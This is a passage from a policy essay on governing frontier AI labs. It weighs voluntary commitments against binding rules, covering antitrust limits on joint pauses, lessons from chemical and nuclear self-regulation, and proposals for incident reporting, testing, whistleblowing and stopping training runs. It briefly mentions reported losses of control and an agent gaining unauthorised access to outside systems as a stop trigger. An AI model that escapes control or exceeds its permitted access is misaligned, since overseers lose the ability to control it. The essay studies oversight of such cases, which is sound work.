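| Appointing Paul Christiano looks like a "PR move" | He joined seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and before the deadline | Judgment of intent |
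| OpenAI dropped safety from its mission | A mission statement changed, but the legal purpose that campaigners quoted in April 2025 didn't mention safety either | Fact with a disputed meaning |
| OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring | Two of the four closed in 2024, before the restructuring, and OpenAI disputes a third closure | Partly wrong |
| OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and a director hold shares | Court documents support it. Whether it broke a rule depends on who approved the contract and what they knew | Possible breach |

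The claim about safety teams shows why it is useful to read beyond the summary. The *OpenAI Report Card*'s summary dates all four team closures after the restructuring, but the longer explanation underneath spreads them over "roughly two years".

Not For Private Gain (2026) more carefully separated what it knew from what it suspected in its September review of the same agreements. A review like this is less appealing to share than a bad grade, but more useful to a lawyer in the attorney general's office. A group with enough time could publish both, linking every grade to a clause, a date and a document, and invite OpenAI to correct mistakes beforehand.

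### Public opinion

Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules.

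Gallup's question is tougher because it mentions a downside. But it combines AI safety with data security, so someone who cares only about privacy would give the same answer as someone who fears losing control of AI. Pew's question doesn't specify a kind of AI. Neither result shows support for a particular law, such as a licensing system for frontier models. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed opinions.

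It is much less clear that these opinions change votes. Someone can want AI rules and still choose a candidate because of rent or health care, and neither survey measured what people would give up to get them. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws suggests that politicians saw little to gain from opposing regulation, but senators also had other reasons, including states' rights.

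Customers have reacted to a lab's decision at least once. After OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day. The jump shows that people were angry and that switching is easy, but not that they stayed away, and the dispute was about military contracts rather than safety testing. A boycott is more likely to influence a lab if its organizers say which decision by the lab would end it.

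#### Voting on AI directly

In California, citizens and companies can put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were preparing competing measures on AI and children but agreed to support a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have strictly limited minors' use of companion chatbots. Common Sense Media called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country and said that rival measures would confuse voters.

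In March 2026, EPIC and other groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the ballot initiative. They objected that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. A measure that makes it harder for families to sue weakens one of the few legal remedies the public has against a lab, even if Common Sense Media was right that a compromise with OpenAI was more likely to pass. Voters should check a ballot measure for such limits before they look at who supports it.

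### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. Its members hear from experts and advocates, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. An assembly can deal with more complicated questions than a survey can, such as how much risk a lab should be allowed to take before it has to stop.

Ireland's citizens' assembly is the best-known success. Its 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country loosen its constitutional restrictions on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy, most of which President Macron promised to pass on "without a filter". The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the members gave its response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. The two assemblies worked in similar ways,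 but only the Irish one led to a vote that politicians had to respect.

AI labs have tried smaller versions. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles. Participants could influence how a model talks, but not whether the company should build or release a more dangerous one.

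An assembly on that question would need much more access to a lab's evidence, and its members would depend on experts who disagree with one another. It would also be too slow to judge individual releases when labs bring out new models every few weeks. It could instead decide something that changes less often, such as the highest probability of a catastrophe that the public will accept. A legislature could commission the assembly and commit in advance to voting on its recommendations, so that neither the labs nor the government could ignore them.

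## Choosing between voluntary commitments and binding rules

Even if the public agreed on how much risk to accept, someone would have to hold the labs to that limit. The labs can promise to respect it, or a legislature can require them to. Several arrangements fall between these two, and the best choice depends on the duty.

### The case for voluntary commitments

A lab can act on a voluntary commitment immediately, while a binding rule may take longer to apply. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026, and METR's team was working there by October 15. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but developers do not have to comply until January 2027.

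Labs also know their models better than anyone else. The engineers who ran a training stage can often tell when a test has stopped measuring anything useful, and they can replace it the same week. A lab's policy can cover its work in every country, which no state law can do.

Amodei thinks good practices also spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did, which fits his account, but pressure over the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI reason to act.

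### The case for binding rules

A lab can change its own policy within a week, whether to improve it or to remove a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, partly because its competitors were racing ahead. A law stays in force when a chief executive leaves, when investors want faster growth or when a rival releases a better model. It also covers labs that would never volunteer, which may be the ones that most need a rule.

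Binding rules let outsiders compel evidence too. California's investigation of OpenAI, for example, produced the alleged admission of over 80 losses of control.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. A slowdown tends to benefit whoever is ahead. It might still be a good idea, but it would be better if someone other than the leader set the terms.

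### OpenAI's 2025 letter to California

OpenAI argued in detail against extra state rules in August 2025, while California was considering SB 53. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, asked the state to treat some frontier developers as already compliant. A developer would qualify by signing a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or by making a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates models for national security risks.

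Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent requirements. When it published the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of rules from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers from rules that large companies can more easily handle. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if their American rivals had to follow inconsistent ones.

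His point about expertise is good, since some tests require classified information that a federal agency can handle and a state usually can't. But under his proposal, a developer could have satisfied California's law by signing a document, even if it then didn't comply with it. If the developer broke the EU code, California would have had to rely on European officials to respond. The state could reduce duplication and still enforce its law by accepting the same report that a developer sends to the EU, while keeping its own power to penalize a false or missing one.

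A year later, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53, the law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. It had already paid for many such safeguards, so the rule would have cost its competitors more than it cost OpenAI.

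### Where the two sides disagree

#### Whether regulators know enough

Amodei describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A law that names a particular test could be out of date before it takes effect. Anthropic therefore proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and help keep the guidance current. Courts and fixed procedures would limit the agency's discretion.

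An agency also needs enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the requirement would do little more than briefly delay releases.

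Regulators need different levels of expertise for different duties, and far less to read an incident report than to decide whether a training run is safe. One way to test whether an agency is ready for the harder duties would be to give its evaluators and a lab's own team the same unreleased model for the same number of weeks, then compare the problems they find. If the agency's evaluators kept missing serious problems, the agency would not be ready to set technical limits.

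#### Whether rules favor large firms

In 2025, OpenAI told Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's 2026 requests. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June 2026 call for mandatory testing would attract the same suspicion.

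A monitoring rule that cost every covered developer $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, but about 0.015% from one earning $68 billion. Startups below the threshold would pay nothing, so the burden would be heaviest for the smallest companies above it. Regulators could collect data on actual compliance costs and check whether companies keep their revenue just under $500 million. If they do, duties that increase gradually with revenue would work better than a single threshold.

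#### Whether liability makes labs promise and disclose less

In its voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a dangerous model, but it makes no such promise in the framework it wrote to satisfy the law. We would expect this difference if liability discouraged companies from making promises, but this is only one company, and the two documents have different purposes.

Whether binding rules discourage labs from making voluntary promises probably depends on what the law penalizes. A law that enforces only a lab's own promises discourages the lab from making them. If the law requires every lab to answer the same questions, a lab that says less violates it. Researchers could test this by counting the measurable promises in each company's framework before and after SB 53 took effect, then comparing the change with the change at companies too small for the law to cover.

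#### Whether development moves elsewhere

Lehane warned that a liability regime could push small developers out of California. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed since SB 53 took effect, but the law requires little of them and its fines are tiny, so they had little reason to leave. Moving also wouldn't exempt a lab from rules like New York's, which cover models deployed in the state. The lab would still have to comply or give up its customers there.

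Foreign competition is a harder problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The best evidence would come from comparing where companies put new data centers and senior researchers before and after a strict rule. No government is known to have ordered a frontier lab to stop a training run, so nobody has yet observed how labs respond to the strictest kind of rule.

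#### Whether one lab can slow down alone

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models in November. A lab can therefore slow down without anyone else's agreement, at least for a while, but it is less clear that this makes the world safer. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause for six months, and none did. Anthropic has argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing.

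A long pause would also be expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Anthropic's current pause could provide some evidence about whether voluntary commitments work. Observers can record what its rivals release during the pause, whether any of them adopt similar safeguards and how many customers Anthropic loses. If rivals follow, voluntary leadership works better than skeptics think. If they take the customers instead, a longer slowdown will need a law or an agreement among the labs.

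### When competitors agree on safety limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that labs in democratic countries agree to set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, under the "rule of reason." But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. One kind is an agreement to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like that.

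Even if a court heard the argument, it might not accept safety as an antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A judge might see catastrophic AI risk differently, but a lab that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

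A pause is more likely to hold if the labs make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating. But those same features would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and that they did so largely on September 12, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

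*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Public praise for an essay seems like weak evidence of an agreement, especially if nobody committed to a date or a limit. The next plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the labs turned the proposal into a precise plan.

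#### Whether the labs need a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both could be right. Each lab can do much of the work alone, such as admitting evaluators and publishing their findings, but a common limit on the speed of development would require an agreement among the labs.

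Legal uncertainty already discourages less ambitious cooperation. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers don't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models, but the International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that they were unsure how much they could legally share. In February 2026, federal agencies asked for comments on new general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, having withdrawn the previous ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged the agencies to include safe harbors, meaning defined kinds of AI safety work that would not break antitrust law.

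Congress has considered going further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. The administration is suspicious of the idea. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei described a narrow waiver.

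The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, and another preferred to regulate AI directly.

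Federal antitrust guidance might be enough for labs to share testing methods or security warnings. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But federal guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing for triple damages. For a joint pause, Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that stop when the law requires it are not conspiring. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to prefer a binding rule for a pause, the measure that labs find hardest to take alone.

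### Evidence from the chemical and nuclear industries

#### Responsible Care

In 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main American chemical trade association started a program called Responsible Care. The association required all its members to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. As with AI safety frameworks, the companies chose their own targets. They also assessed their own progress. When researchers examined the program a decade later, the association had not expelled any members for failing to comply.

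*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known evaluation. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that factories had to file by law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the program. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect, but that estimate was based on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

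Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later studied 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants using data from 1988 to 2001. Companies might have joined because of how their pollution was already changing, so the researchers tried to correct for this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join without directly changing pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

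Members' plants did no better than statistically similar plants outside the program, and in several models their air pollution intensity, roughly toxic emissions per employee, was 7% to 9% higher. Looking only at members' progress would have wrongly suggested that the program worked, because in the raw figures intensity fell by 11.8% a year at their plants and only 2.6% at others.

Responsible Care may have helped in ways the studies missed. The whole industry improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the program might have drawn attention to companies outside it. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a security program with outside verification. Neither study covers the revised program.

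#### Nuclear peer review

American nuclear operators had more success, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. If a plant's managers ignored its criticism, the institute could take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close the plant. The institute did this twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

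The nuclear evidence is a case study, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from peer review. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a program at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The contrast with chemicals is still useful because both industries feared for their reputations after an accident, but only the nuclear operators had a regulator that could act on what their peers found.

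#### How AI differs

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few companies, which makes it easier for each to watch the others. But AI labs compete for customers, whereas American nuclear operators faced little economic competition when they set up their peer reviews. A utility could share a safety improvement or shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. The chemical studies were possible only because a law had required comparable emissions reports for years, and AI has no equivalent yet. Reactors stay in one place and change slowly, while a lab can run a model in several countries and replace it within months. These differences make an AI version of the nuclear institute harder to run and a regulator with real powers more important.

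### Forms between a promise and a law

| Form | Who writes the terms | Who can enforce them | How a lab can avoid them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy that the law makes enforceable | The lab | Usually a state attorney general | Promise less, or weaken the policy before breaking it |
| Contract with an outside body | The lab and that body | The outside body, through a court or arbitrator | Refuse to sign, or let the contract expire |
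| Conditions on a corporate approval | The company and the officials whose approval it needs | Those officials | Avoid any transaction that needs approval |

Laws such as California's SB 53 require labs to follow the safety policies they write for themselves. This approach uses the labs' own knowledge and can take effect quickly, but it needs a legal minimum to keep labs from promising less.

Contracts can go further because a lab can use one to give an outsider the power to halt its work. Felstead discusses a proposal in which each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and trigger pauses. Separate contracts are easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct pact between labs. But if one lab's failed test also stopped its rivals' work, a court might still treat the arrangement as a joint restriction on output.

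A contract also needs a serious penalty. A lab could deposit $500 million and lose it if it resumed training without the auditor's consent, but even that might be too little, because Anthropic earned as much in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026. A court order to stop training would probably be a better remedy.

Conditions on an approval can be very demanding, as OpenAI's agreement with California shows. But officials can impose them only when a company needs their approval, and they have less leverage once the deal closes. Such conditions work better for governing a single company than for regulating a whole industry.

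These forms can also be stages. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs first publish their decisions, then give an outsider authority by contract, and that a law later make the arrangement permanent. They found that almost all of the fifty older safeguards they examined began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among banks and later became law. An early promise can therefore be a step towards a law, as long as nobody uses it as a reason not to pass one.

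### A worked choice for four duties

#### Incident reporting

A binding rule suits incident reporting best. Labs have a reason to hide embarrassing incidents, and a regulator can receive a report without understanding every detail of a model. Reporting costs little, and common definitions let officials compare companies, as emissions reports did in the chemical industry.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But another company might not, which is another reason to extend laws like SB 53 to unauthorized access that injures nobody. To encourage honesty, a law could reduce the penalty for a problem that a lab reports promptly and increase it for one that the lab conceals. Labs could still share near misses voluntarily, since a legal duty to report every odd result would make the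 important ones hard to find.

#### Pre-release testing

Here the law should require the test but leave most of the method to guidance that experts can update. Labs can too easily skip a voluntary test when a release is late, and a method written into statute would soon be out of date. A public body should choose the evaluator or do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs.

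The agency would need enough staff. If each of five labs released a model every six weeks and each test took six weeks, five full teams would be busy all year. If the agency was too slow to meet a deadline, the law could allow one short extension with written reasons, so that understaffing would not cancel the test or block a model forever. The agency would also need the power to delay a release if the test found a serious danger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

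#### Whistleblower protection

Protection from retaliation should be required by law at every lab, regardless of revenue. A company's promise not to retaliate is least reliable when an employee needs it, because by then the company and the employee are in conflict. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how much pressure a lab can put on people who want to speak out.

The usual objections to binding rules are weak when the rule bans retaliation against people who report danger. Judges already handle retaliation cases and don't need to know how to align a model to decide them. A company that doesn't retaliate would spend very little to comply, so the rule would hardly favor large firms or drive companies abroad. Until legislatures extend this protection to contractors, labs should include it in their contracts, so that a contractor could at least sue over a breach.

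#### Stopping a training run

A lab should first bind itself by contract, and a legislature should then extend the same duty to every frontier lab. A promise alone is too weak, because the lab would have to keep it when it had the most to lose by stopping. A law alone might come too late, and legislators don't yet know enough to write a good list of technical triggers.

The contract could start with one easily recognized trigger. If an agent gained access to an outside system without permission, the lab would stop the run, and an outside supervisor would decide when it could restart. To limit the damage from a mistaken stop, the stop order could expire after 14 days unless the supervisor gave written reasons to extend it. The contract would bind only the lab that signed it, so it would carry little antitrust risk.

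A lab that stopped alone could lose customers to one that carried on. Once a few labs had used the trigger and corrected its flaws, a statute could apply it to all of them, so they would no longer need an agreement with one another. An agency could update the technical details, and a court could review each order quickly. The statute could not stop a lab in a country that had not adopted it, so governments would also need a way to check one another's compliance.
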